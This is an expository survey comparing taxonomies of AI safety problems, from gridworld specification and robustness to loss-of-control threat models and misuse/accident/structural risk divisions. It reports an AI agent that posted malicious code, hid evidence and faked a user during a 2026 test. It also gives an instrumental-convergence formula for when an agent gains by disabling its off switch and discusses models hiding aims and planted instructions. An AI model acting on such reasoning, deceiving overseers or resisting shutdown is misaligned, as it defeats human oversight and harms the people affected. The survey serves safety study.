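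### Adding assurance and monitoring

Some safety research helps people understand a system without changing what it does. Leike and colleagues left out interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its outputs, because they found it hard to turn into a gridworld. In 2018 Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini of DeepMind, the laboratory that produced the gridworlds, proposed a division that could include it: specification, robustness and assurance. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020) describes assurance as understanding an AI system and keeping control of it, including the ability to turn it off safely.

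That paper illustrates robustness with a robot vacuum cleaner that breaks a vase because it has never encountered one and does not recognise that it is fragile. In the office cleaning robot example, the broken vase was a side effect of a wrong objective. An observer cannot tell these problems apart from the broken pieces alone, but can ask whether the robot would still break the vase if it knew exactly what would happen. If it would, the objective is at fault; otherwise, the robot needs to learn about vases.

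The three terms spread to policy research, where CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, organised an introductory series on AI safety around them. In *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, Toner and Acharya (2022) instead chose robustness, interpretability and reward learning. These topics are narrower. For example, assurance includes off switches, which fall outside interpretability.

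"Assurance" has since also acquired a broader meaning. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) uses it for the whole process of determining whether a system performs as expected, and treats specification as one of the requirements of that process. DeepMind's division puts specification and assurance in separate classes. The meaning of "robustness", by contrast, has narrowed. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* had used it for verification, validity, security and control together, so it originally covered wrong objectives, which DeepMind placed outside it.

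Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, replaced assurance with monitoring and added a class for the world around the system. Their division has four parts:

| Class | Aim | Example of a research topic |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Withstand rare events and attacks | Stop signs on unusual objects, such as a shirt or an open gate |
| Monitoring | Detect hazards, misuse and hidden abilities | Models whose "70% chance of rain" comes true 70% of the time |
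| Alignment | Give systems objectives that reflect human values | Measures of wellbeing to replace clicks and watch time |
| Systemic safety | Reduce dangers in a system's surroundings | Machine learning that finds and repairs insecure software |

The classes are kinds of defence, and Hendrycks and colleagues connect them to hazard, exposure and vulnerability, the three factors in the risk formula. In their example of a wet floor, a fan that dries the floor reduces the hazard, as systemic safety does, and a warning sign reduces exposure, as monitoring does. Young adults are less vulnerable to a fall than elderly people, and robustness similarly makes AI systems less vulnerable. Alignment makes the AI system itself less hazardous.

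A list organised by defence can include problems that a list organised by cause of accident would exclude. Anomaly detection, for instance, can warn an operator about a broken sensor or a user trying to design a weapon. Amodei and colleagues had set aside weapons and other misuse. The drawback is that the categories overlap, because most hazards need more than one defence. Hendrycks and colleagues put reward hacking, which they call proxy gaming, under alignment, but draw the main remedies from robustness and monitoring.

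### Five problems that changed places

The table shows where five problems appear in these lists and in *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*, which the AI company Anthropic published in 2025.

| Problem | Amodei and colleagues, 2016 | Leike and colleagues, 2017 | DeepMind's division, 2018 | Hendrycks and colleagues, 2021 | Anthropic, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Wrong objective | Specification | Specification | Alignment | Scalable oversight |
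| Adversarial examples | Partly reward hacking, partly set aside as security | Robustness | Robustness | Robustness | Adversarial robustness |
| Safe exploration | Inadequate data or model | Robustness | Robustness | No heading | No heading |
| Interpretability | Set aside as transparency | Left out | Assurance | Monitoring | Evaluating alignment, and AI control |
| Interruptibility | An aside under side effects | Specification | Assurance | No heading | No heading |

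Reward hacking moved to a different category because developers began to set rewards differently. The boat's designers wrote a reward formula with a loophole. The makers of a chatbot often rely on people to judge its answers, and the chatbot can learn to exploit their mistakes. Anthropic compares this to a student who writes what a less intelligent teacher will mark as correct. This makes reward hacking an oversight problem, because the mistake is now in the judging.

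Adversarial examples are inputs designed to make a model make a mistake, such as a road sign with a misleading sticker. Their place in a list depends on which model is under attack. Amodei and colleagues discuss them under reward hacking because, when a model calculates the reward, the attacker may be the agent itself, which can find inputs that earn undeserved points. An outside attacker would have come under security, which they did not cover. Later lists put both kinds of attack under robustness. By 2025 the usual example was a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a chatbot to answer a request it should refuse.

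Lists of safety problems stopped giving safe exploration its own heading as attention shifted from robots to language models. Hendrycks and colleagues still cite work on it, but only in a passage about unintended consequences. The heading probably disappeared because a language model can produce millions of bad answers during training without breaking anything. This does not solve the problem, which matters again when an agent learns by acting on real bank accounts or computer networks. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* still lists it among the classical problems for such agents.

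Interpretability does not appear in the first two lists, but later lists include it in several places. Hendrycks and colleagues want to inspect models for hidden functions, such as a backdoor that makes a face recognition system admit anyone wearing a particular piece of jewellery. Anthropic also wants to know whether a model behaves well for the right reasons, which would help predict its behaviour in untested situations.

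Interruptibility changed class because it concerns both an agent's objective and people's control over the agent. The objective may give the agent a reason to resist interruption, as in the warehouse, and people also need a switch that works. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* brings interruptibility back as a principle for AI agents and mostly addresses the switch. It recommends that developers build shutdown mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning loop, where the agent cannot tamper with them. It also recommends that whoever controls the agent's environment reverse the agent's effects when necessary, since stopping an agent does not undo a payment it has already made.

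### How later agendas regrouped the problems

Anthropic asked members of its alignment team to describe problems they thought important and then sorted the answers, rather than starting from a principle of division. The main headings are evaluating capabilities, evaluating alignment, AI control, scalable oversight and adversarial robustness. A miscellaneous section covers problems that fit nowhere else, such as the risk that many AI agents, each well behaved, produce a bad result together.

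The purpose had also narrowed, from preventing accidents of any size, as Amodei and colleagues wanted, to preventing catastrophes such as mass loss of life or permanent loss of human control. This explains why Anthropic included AI control, a heading with no counterpart in 2016. AI control means surrounding a model with enough safeguards that it could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried. A second model might check everything the first one writes. Such safeguards are useful whether the first model has a wrong objective or a fragile one, so identifying the cause matters less.

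Google DeepMind, the laboratory behind the division into specification, robustness and assurance, no longer organises its work that way. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists its teams for amplified oversight, interpretability, risk assessment, mitigations and loss of control, among others. Most of these teams are named after a task or a threat.

Other papers kept only parts of the old lists under "safety". *Survey of Trustworthy AI* (2023) uses the term only for the four specification problems from the gridworlds and puts robustness in another branch of its classification. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) keeps robustness, monitoring and systemic safety together but makes alignment a separate problem. Helping agents cope with moving lava, which is a robustness problem, therefore counts as safety work only in the second paper.

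*AI Safety in Generative AI Large Language Models* (Chua, Li and colleagues, 2024) divides problems by technical source: data, model, prompts, alignment and scale. This helps a developer find the part to repair, but it groups some dissimilar problems together. The "scale" class, for example, includes both scalable oversight and catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses old skills as it learns new ones.

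### When nobody can write down the objective

Leike and colleagues could calculate R* because they had built the worlds and written R* themselves. They acknowledge that in real applications R* exists only implicitly, in the behaviour the designer wants, and that the designer has no more access to it than the agent does. CSET notes that designers often struggle to express their intentions in precise mathematical language.

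People can often judge a case without a formula. Anyone can see that a boat going back and forth is not racing, and one clear example shows that R and R* differ. But no number of good laps can show that R and R* agree everywhere, so designers can discover that they have a specification problem but can rarely be certain that they have only a robustness problem.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) proposes learning a reward function from people, on the assumption that a model can learn their intentions accurately enough. Whether a failure counts as a specification or a robustness problem then depends on which part of the system one examines. Suppose a pharmacy trains its chatbot with a reward model, a second model that predicts how pharmacists would rate each answer. The pharmacists rated very few answers about children, and the reward model gives high scores to confident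 answers that state the wrong dose for a child. For the chatbot, this is a specification problem, because its reward differs from what the pharmacists want. For the reward model, it is a robustness problem, because predicting the ratings was the right objective but the questions were unlike those in its training data. Both descriptions are correct, and both lead to the same repair, collecting more ratings of answers about children.

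More ratings help less when the raters cannot tell which answers are right. Anthropic describes this problem in the same notation as the gridworlds. R might stand for the answers that human raters judge correct, and R* for those that are correct. A model that can predict where the two differ may learn to exploit the gap. Researchers can study this with tasks where they know R* but train the model on something worse. In one such experiment, researchers used the much weaker GPT-2 to train GPT-4. The method depends on the weak model's mistakes resembling those that people will make when they supervise stronger systems, and nobody can yet check this directly.

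In the cases so far, R* existed but was hard to find. Hendrycks and colleagues also discuss questions that people have not settled, such as what to do if many people spend most of their time talking to chatbots instead of to each other. If a company wants a companion chatbot that is good for its users, some people will count hours of daily conversation as a success and others as a harm, and they may change their minds in ten years. The company can still compare R with any one of these views, but it cannot say whether the chatbot has a specification problem until someone decides whose view counts, which more data about the chatbot will not settle.

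## Loss of control: how researchers on existential risk divide the problem

A company that gives a companion chatbot the wrong objective can usually switch it off and retrain it. Researchers on existential risk ask what happens if people can no longer do that, which they call loss of control. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training chatbots on people's ratings, described an extreme form in a Toronto lecture series in November 2026. Wells reports in *Driverless* (2026) that Christiano used "AI takeover" to mean that AI systems would pursue goals and decide what happens on Earth. A president who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the American military.

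Lists of loss-of-control problems depend on a threat model with several premises. Some entries will seem pointless to a reader who rejects one of these premises, while a reader who accepts them all will find serious gaps in other lists.

### Four premises

A chain of pharmacies might hand its purchasing to an AI agent and tell it to keep every shop stocked at the lowest cost. The threat model first assumes that such systems will outperform people. The agent's deals might become so complicated that no manager could tell a good one from a bad one. At the same lectures, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, compared this to a five-year-old supervising an adult, according to *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026).

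This premise changes the problem of scalable oversight. For Amodei and colleagues, oversight was difficult mostly because checking takes time, since designers could find the dirt under the rug if they had a few hours. Extra hours may not help if the agent is better at purchasing than everyone who checks it. If it never gets that good, an experienced buyer can supervise it much like a new employee.

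The next premise is that AI systems will pursue goals over long periods. The agent might accept losses this month to get lower prices next year. The goal its training produced then matters a great deal, because it may differ from the one its designers intended. For example, the agent could have learned to keep the stock database showing full shelves, which is easier than filling them. Without this premise, a wrong goal still leads to bad orders, but the agent does not place them as part of a long-term plan.

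According to the third premise, power is useful for almost any goal. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence. Money, computing power and access to accounts would all help the agent stock shops, and so would continuing to run, as in the warehouse gridworld. Let V be the value of reaching the goal as the agent measures it, p the probability that people will otherwise shut it down first, and c the cost of disabling the switch. An agent that leaves the switch alone expects (1 − p)V, and an agent that disables it gets V − c. Disabling the switch therefore pays whenever

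pV > c

If V is 100 and c is 5, any chance of a shutdown above 5% is enough. The goal affects only V, so the same reasoning applies to an agent that stocks pharmacies and one that proves theorems. This reasoning assumes that the agent compares long-term outcomes and can find a way to reach the switch.

Research on shutdown and on limiting an agent's influence responds to this premise. If the premise is false, managers can turn off a badly designed agent and correct it, so a wrong objective is a serious but temporary mistake.

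The last premise is that AI systems may hide their aims. An agent that expects to be retrained if its aims are discovered has a reason to behave well in tests and wait. Researchers who take this seriously look for hidden abilities and work on interpretability and AI control. If the premise is false, these problems would not disappear entirely, because tests can miss faults for many other reasons. But the results of a good test would not depend on whether the model could recognise it as a test.

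Modest disagreements about each premise can produce a large disagreement about whether all four are true. Someone who gives each premise a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, gets about 24% for all four. Someone who gives each one 40% gets less than 3%. These figures cover only catastrophes that require all four premises, and some researchers think a catastrophe could happen without them all.

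### MIRI's two agendas

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published one of the first technical agendas based on this threat model. Soares and Fallenstein's *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (2014) starts from systems much more intelligent than people and sorts the research into three parts.

Its work on highly reliable agent designs is about how such a system should reason. One problem is logical uncertainty, which arises when an agent has all the relevant facts but not enough time to work out what follows from them. Another is how a system can trust a more intelligent replacement that it designs. It cannot predict each of the replacement's decisions, because if it could, it would already be as intelligent, so it needs some other reason to trust it.

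Error tolerance is about what happens when the designers make a mistake. MIRI wanted "corrigible" systems, which do not deceive or obstruct people who try to correct them. Rewarding an agent as much for shutting down as for finishing its task removes its reason to disable its off switch, but does not give it a reason to keep the switch working.

The third part, value specification, is the problem of how a system can learn what people want from incomplete evidence. Suppose the purchasing agent learns from ten years of orders, none of them placed during a shortage. Those records do not show whether managers would want it to hoard medicine during one.

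The three parts depend on the premises to different degrees. Value specification is useful for any system that learns from examples, but nearly all of the work on successors would lose its purpose if AI never became able to design successors. MIRI's researchers defended starting with theory by comparing it to chess. In 1950, Claude Shannon described how a machine with unlimited computing power could play perfectly, which made clear what a practical chess program had to approximate, though it didn't provide one. The comparison assumes that alignment, like chess, has an ideal solution that someone can write down. This theoretical work later became known as agent foundations, and its share of the field has shrunk.

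In 2016 Taylor, Yudkowsky, LaVictoire and Critch, also at MIRI, wrote *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. It assumes that powerful AI will resemble existing machine learning, and covers how to specify objectives and how to avoid disaster when they are slightly wrong. The last column of the table shows which premise matters most to each of the paper's eight topics, although MIRI did not sort them this way.

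| Topic | What it could mean for the purchasing agent | Premise that matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Inductive ambiguity identification | Ask the managers when old orders leave a question open | None |
| Robust human imitation | Buy as a skilled human buyer would | Long-term goals |
| Informed oversight | Help managers judge deals they could not assess alone | Outperforming people |
| Generalizable environmental goals | Fill the shelves, not just the database | Long-term goals |
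| Conservative concepts | Keep to orders that are clearly normal | None |
| Impact measures | Stock the shops without ruining the suppliers | Usefulness of power |
| Mild optimization | Stop looking for savings when costs are low enough | Usefulness of power |
| Averting instrumental incentives | Have no reason to deceive managers or resist a shutdown | Usefulness of power |

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* appeared in the same year, and the two lists have much in common. Impact measures correspond to negative side effects, informed oversight is close to scalable oversight, and an agent that fills only the database is hacking its reward. But *Concrete Problems* has no heading for averting instrumental incentives. Researchers who disagree about whether power is useful for every goal can still work on side effects together, because a cleaning robot that breaks vases is a problem either way.

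### Prepotent AI

Andrew Critch and David Krueger later wrote, in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), that they knew of no technical agenda that explicitly discussed existential risk from AI at length. They tried to provide such a discussion while relying on as few premises as possible.

Critch and Krueger's central term is "prepotent" AI. An AI system or technology is prepotent if its deployment would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, and no group of people could then stop or reverse the transformation, even if they all agreed to try. The definition does not require superintelligence or a system with goals. Critch and Krueger name three abilities that might each be enough to make an AI prepotent: doing science and engineering better than the world's best experts combined, copying itself faster than people can respond, and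 manipulating whole nations. They compare an AI that copies itself to a virus, which can kill an animal without being more intelligent than it.

A prepotent system need not be deadly, but Critch and Krueger think one built without great care probably would be. People need air, water, food and temperatures within narrow limits, while machines can already operate on Mars. Most large changes to the Earth would therefore make it uninhabitable for people. This "human fragility argument" is convincing for a system picked at random from all the systems that could transform the planet. But developers do not pick at random, and Critch and Krueger accept that the danger depends on how much effort goes into safety. They do not estimate how much would be enough.

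Critch and Krueger call a prepotent system "misaligned" if humanity could not survive its deployment, which is an unusual use of the word. A system that exterminated humanity on its owner's orders would count as misaligned, while one that took over against everyone's wishes but kept people alive would not. They chose survival as the criterion because people can agree on it more easily than on what makes a future good.

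They then classify the ways such a system could come into use, with questions about its developers:

| Question, in order | Class if the answer is yes |
|---|---|
| Was there no single team mainly responsible for it? | Uncoordinated development |
| Did the team fail to recognise that it was or would become prepotent? | Unrecognised prepotence |
| Did the team fail to recognise that it was or would become misaligned? | Unrecognised misalignment |
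| Did it come into use without the team's permission? | Involuntary deployment |
| Did the team permit its use? | Voluntary deployment |

The questions come in a fixed order, so each event belongs to exactly one class, as it should in a taxonomy. But the order also classifies some events oddly. If thieves stole and released a system whose developers had never realised how powerful it was, the event would count as unrecognised prepotence, and a security engineer looking for thefts under involuntary deployment would miss it.

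Critch and Krueger add four social conditions that make these events more likely: races between developers, people losing their economic role to AI, people becoming mentally or physically weaker as they rely on it, and poor public discussion of the danger. Unlike the five classes, these four conditions are not meant to be a complete list.

### One or many people, one or many systems

*ARCHES* sorts its 29 research directions by how many people give AI a task and how many AI systems carry it out. An organisation counts as one person if it is united enough for the AI system to treat it as one.

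| | One AI system | Several AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| One person or united organisation | A pharmacy chain and its purchasing agent: 12 directions, such as learning preferences | The chain and a team of agents: 8 directions, such as learning with human supervision at several levels |
| Several people or organisations | Rival chains that share an agent: 5 directions, such as shared control over what it runs | Rival chains, each with its own agents: 4 directions, such as stable outcomes that people can live with |

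Within each cell, Critch and Krueger ask whether people can understand the systems, instruct them, and control them when understanding and instruction fail. For the purchasing agent, that means being able to predict what it will buy, tell it what to buy, and cut off its access to the bank account.

Most technical work on catastrophic risk had focused on the top left cell. Critch and Krueger think this cell will not stay separate from the others for long. If one company builds an agent that reliably does what it wants, it has a reason to sell copies, and competitors have a reason to build their own. Governments and other outsiders will want a share of control, and the company's founders may disagree about how to use the agent.

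Aligning each agent separately would still leave some dangers. Suppose every pharmacy chain has an agent that does exactly what the chain wants. When a drug becomes scarce, each agent buys early, which pushes up the price and leads the others to buy even more. Some towns run out, even though every agent is aligned with its owner. Critch and Krueger give a real example, the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, in which competing trading programs contributed to a sudden fall in American share prices. The crash is evidence that such interactions can surprise people, but it is weaker evidence that people cannot stop them, because the market recovered most of its losses that day.

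Their more extreme scenario is an economy of automated companies that mine, manufacture and trade with one another without needing people. The economy as a whole could be prepotent even if no single company was, and nobody in particular would be responsible for making it safe.

An optimist could answer that people will coordinate by ordinary political means. Critch and Krueger describe this view fairly, and mention the Montreal Protocol, which banned chemicals that damage the ozone layer only 14 years after scientists discovered the damage. They do not try to predict which side is right, but argue that people should prepare technical solutions for many systems and many owners before they need them. That seems a reasonable case for a longer list, but it does not make the top left cell less important. Critch and Krueger expect research in that cell to help with the other three, and they put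 more of their own research directions in it than in any other.

### Different reasons for the same concern

People who worry about existential risk from AI do not all share one threat model. At a conference on beneficial AI that the Future of Life Institute held in 2019, the participants' reasons were varied enough to separate into at least six arguments:

| Argument | Where it directs attention |
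|---|---|
| A system that maximises almost any goal would be dangerous | Limits on how hard systems pursue goals |
| Nobody knows how to make a system adopt a chosen goal | What training produces inside a model |
| Developers may reach very capable AI with existing methods | Alignment of ordinary machine learning |
| People may not be safe with extreme power, even if they mean well | Human judgement and institutions |
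| Careless or malicious people may cause a disaster with AI | Misuse and dangerous inventions |
| AI will change the world so much that steering it is valuable | Forecasting and general preparation |

Someone can accept any of these arguments and reject the rest. A person worried about humans having extreme power might see a perfectly obedient AI as part of the danger, while a person worried about training would see it as most of the solution. The arguments also overlap, and the first three can be read as parts of a single argument that AI would make humanity only the second most powerful species.

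Early writers concentrated on maximisers and on systems that rapidly improve themselves, but by then writers were paying more attention to training and the effects of more computing power. A field that keeps its conclusion while changing its reasons may be rationalising, but several reasons can also be correct at once. In the 1930s, people could have feared nuclear weapons because of accidents, wars or terrorists, and their disagreement would not have made the weapons safe. Some early writers had also made several of the later arguments, so the shift looks partly like a change of emphasis.

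In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) examined how such ideas spread. They analysed four parts of the community: career advice and web forums, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. They trace the community's ideas to the study of existential risk, to effective altruism (a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good) and to longtermism (which gives great weight to the distant future). In their account, the activities that recruit people and those that produce knowledge reinforce each other. For instance, a student could choose a career on one organisation's advice, learn the arguments on a forum and then enter a competition whose judges already accept those arguments.

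This gives outsiders a reason to check whether agreement within the community reflects independent judgements. It does not show that the shared beliefs are false, and the study was not designed to test them. Researchers in established sciences also recruit students and reward work they value, but in most of those fields they can test the central claims more directly.

### Are the premises speculative?

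The main objection to the threat model is that its premises are speculation about systems nobody has built. Amodei and colleagues left superintelligence out of their list partly for this reason. Critch and Krueger also acknowledge that thinking about future catastrophes involves a lot of speculation, and wrote in 2020 that AI at the time posed no existential risk.

One reply is that people could lose control before there is conclusive evidence of the danger. This is a good reason to do some research early, but the same argument would justify preparing for almost any imaginable disaster, so it can't settle how much attention loss of control deserves. Critch and Krueger also point out that many of the relevant problems already exist in smaller versions. Work on those is useful even if the premises are wrong, provided that the solutions still work on stronger systems, since a safety method that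 works only on weak systems could create false confidence.

By 2026 researchers could also look at what AI agents had done. In a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately given it internet access, and its usual safeguards against hacking were off. In nine of 43 runs, it took unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In Toronto, Christiano described what was apparently the worst case. Field reports that an agent posted malicious code to a public software project, hid evidence from the project's maintainer, and created a fake user to argue for the code.

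People interpret such incidents very differently. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames poor operational security, but also the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) includes the test in a review of the year since Yudkowsky and Soares published their book of the same name. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) considers "rogue" an unhelpful comparison with people that obscures other important issues.

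The test's results fit the premises about power and concealment. The agent gained access and influence because they were useful for a small task, and it deceived someone who was in the way, all without any grand ambition. But the test gives little evidence of goals that last beyond a single task. Deceiving a stranger during an exercise is also different from behaving well for months to mislead one's developers.

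Anthropic now assesses this threat model in a form familiar to safety engineers. Its *Risk Report* (2026) divides the case into eight claims. These include that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment is very unlikely to be both unknown and present in most situations, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from other kinds of misalignment. The report also lists ways it could be wrong, such as models recognising tests more often than Anthropic believes. It rates the risk as low. The previous rating was "very low", according to a commentary titled *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

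METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this case in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the low rating was probably right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed passages, but did neither.

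If METR is right, the rating depends mostly on AI not yet outperforming people in the ways that matter. It could become outdated as models improve, even if they behave no worse. For a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR had much better access to the company's data. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automating AI research.

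Christiano's forecast is compatible with both reviews, because METR judged existing models and he was talking about their successors. He told the Toronto audience that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", and put the risk for the next year at about 10%, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. He had joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September. Gibbs (2026), in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, quotes him as saying at the time that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

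## Accident, misuse, misalignment or structure: dividing by who is at fault

In the takeover that Christiano describes, AI systems would act against people's wishes. Other harms involve a criminal, a careless engineer or an industry where everyone is rushing. Several lists therefore sort problems by who is at fault, partly because this suggests who should act, such as the police in a case of fraud or engineers when a reward function is badly chosen.

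Three invented cases about the pharmacy chain's purchasing agent can test these lists. In the price cut, a manager tells the agent to make heart tablets 30% cheaper by Friday, whatever it takes. The agent buys from an unlicensed wholesaler, the tablets are too weak, and patients fall ill. The manager did not want that, but did not think about how the agent would find the savings. In the planted instruction, a dishonest supplier hides a line in its online price list telling AI agents to buy the supplier's expired insulin instead of their usual insulin, and the agent obeys. In the rushed release, the agent's developer hears that a rival is about to launch and cuts testing from two months to two weeks. The agent later confuses two drugs with similar names and sends shops the wrong one.

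### When and how a system became dangerous

In *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, Yampolskiy (2015) classifies systems by whether they became dangerous before or after deployment and by the cause, which can be a deliberate act, a mistake, the environment or the system's own changes to itself.

| | On purpose | By mistake | Environment | Independently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before deployment | A programmer sabotages the code | The designers choose goals that conflict with human values | Researchers run a program they found in an alien signal | The system acquires its own goals as it improves itself |
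| After deployment | A hacker makes a system for curing cancer maximise cancer cases | A user gives a poorly considered command | A cosmic ray flips the bit that kept the system friendly | The system discards its friendly rules as irrational biases |

All three cases fit in Yampolskiy's table. The price cut is a mistake after deployment, because it was a poorly considered command. The planted instruction is a deliberate act after deployment, because it is a way of lying to the system. The confusion over drug names is a mistake before deployment, because the fault was already there when the developer released the agent. But the table has no place for the competition that kept testing so short, because its "environment" category covers things like cosmic rays.

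Yampolskiy considers deliberately dangerous AI the most important problem, because someone who wants to do harm can build in every other kind of fault. A system whose makers want it to be dangerous is also not open to the argument, sometimes made by sceptics, that the feared dangers are side effects that may never appear in real systems. Yampolskiy acknowledges that most of the problems fit several cells of the table, and puts each in the most likely one. Slattery and colleagues chose the table as the starting point for their own classification of causes, partly because it was simple.

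### When changing one person would not help

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019) describes an even simpler division, common by then, between misuse and accidents. In misuse, a person uses AI unethically, and malicious use is the clearest case. In an accident, an AI system causes harm by behaving in a way nobody intended.

They object that both terms draw attention to the last step before the harm. When an Uber self-driving car killed someone in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the project.

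Zwetsloot and Dafoe therefore add a "structural perspective", which looks at how AI and incentives shape each other. For example, AI might help one country track another's nuclear missiles and submarines. The other country, afraid of losing its ability to retaliate, might escalate early in a crisis. Nobody would have misused the AI, it would have worked as designed, and the fighting might not involve AI at all.

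They call a cause structural if the risk would stay about the same even if one person or organisation behaved differently. They compare such risks to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set off the slide.

The test gives two answers for the rushed release, depending on whether "the risk" means this mix-up or mix-ups in general. If the developer had tested its agent for two months, it would probably have found the problem with drug names, so changing one company's behaviour would have prevented this mix-up. But its customers might have bought the rival's agent instead, and if that was equally untested, other shops would have received the wrong drug.

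Zwetsloot and Dafoe offer structure as a way of looking at risks, not as a third category alongside accident and misuse, so they do not have to assign each risk to only one. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* points out that a separate class could be defined as risks where structural causes are especially important, but its boundaries would be vague. Most companies have competitors, so some commercial pressure contributes to almost any accident.

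### Recklessness

The price cut is neither clearly misuse nor clearly an accident. Krueger, a co-author of *ARCHES*, argues in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023) that this gap between the categories matters for existential risk, or "x-risk". Krueger expects developers to release dangerous systems negligently because they are willing to accept some risk to everyone for a large benefit to themselves. Calling the result an accident would excuse them by implying that nobody could have foreseen it, while calling it misuse would suggest that someone wanted a disaster, which almost nobody does.

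In the comments, Rohin Shah replied that "accident" does not imply that nobody is at fault, since people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. To Shah, "structural" suggests that nobody was in the wrong. Some of this dispute is about connotations, and a definition could settle that part. Sebastian Farquhar made a point that does not depend on connotations. He noted that harm can be negligent without being intended, which puts it somewhere between the two classes.

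*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) does have a class for it. The paper sorts harms to society as a whole with up to five yes-or-no questions about the people who created the technology.

| Question, in order | Class if the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Is one united group mainly accountable for creating it? | Diffusion of responsibility |
| Did the creators expect it to have a major impact on society? | Bigger than expected |
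| Did they expect it to pose a substantial risk to society? | Worse than expected |
| Did they intend it to harm anyone? | Wilful indifference |
| Are they mainly state actors? | Criminal weaponisation (if yes, state weaponisation) |

In their story about wilful indifference, a company's automated tests reveal that it can gain users by getting existing users to create problems for each other that only the company's tools can solve. Some employees complain, but the company keeps putting off changing the strategy because it is profitable.

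In their story about diffused responsibility, a free program predicts whether a person will be arrested. Employers use it to reject job applicants, some of those rejected steal to survive, and the resulting arrests seem to confirm the predictions. Critch and Russell think Yampolskiy's table misses such cases because he assumes that a system's creators share one intention. Their criticism is mostly fair, although Yampolskiy does mention AI systems that are safe individually but dangerous together, and puts them under "independently".

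The method comes from fault trees in safety engineering. Every question has only two possible answers, so the classes must cover every case. Critch and Russell acknowledge that this alone does not make the classes useful.

The questions are about creators, so what users do doesn't affect the answer. If price cuts like the manager's harmed people on a large enough scale, the class would depend on what the agent's developer had expected, however reckless the managers were. The rushed release would count as wilful indifference if the developer knew that short testing was dangerous, and as "worse than expected" if it thought two weeks was enough.

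The planted instruction is a crime, but it counts as criminal weaponisation only if the supplier is one of the agent's creators. Critch and Russell apply this rule inconsistently. Under criminal weaponisation, they describe someone modifying a delivery drone's software so that the drone can carry explosives, although the software's original makers meant no harm. Yet they give the unexpected repurposing of a research prototype as an example of "bigger than expected".

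### What the system knows

Shah and Farquhar later helped write Google DeepMind's version of the division, in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025). The paper addresses severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. It groups risks by features such as which actor, if any, has bad intentions, because problems that share these features tend to have similar remedies.

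| Class | Question that assigns a case | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Did the user intend to cause harm, against the developer's wishes? | A hacker uses AI to attack critical infrastructure |
| Misalignment | Did the AI knowingly cause harm that the developer did not intend? | An AI gives a convincing answer that it knows is wrong |
| Mistakes | Did a short series of outputs cause harm without the AI knowing that they would? | An agent overloads a power line that needs maintenance |
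| Structural risks | Would the harm have happened even if one person's behaviour, or one system's alignment or safeguards, had been different? | People gradually hand political and economic decisions to AI |

"Knowingly" has an unusually broad meaning here. A system counts as knowing why its output is harmful if it could in principle predict the reason, even if it cannot put the reason into words. Researchers can look for such knowledge with a probe, a small program they train to read information from a model's internal activity. If a bank's model gives lower scores to loan applicants from a minority, Shah and colleagues count the discrimination as misalignment, because the part that lowers the scores is inside the model. But if a chatbot jokes about death to someone at a funeral, and nobody has told it about the funeral, it has made a mistake.

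They draw the line there because the two problems need different kinds of checks. In principle, examining the model is enough to find misalignment. Overseers could rule it out if they knew everything the model knew and approved only outputs they were right to approve. But examining the chatbot would not reveal the funeral, so preventing that mistake requires knowing the setting.

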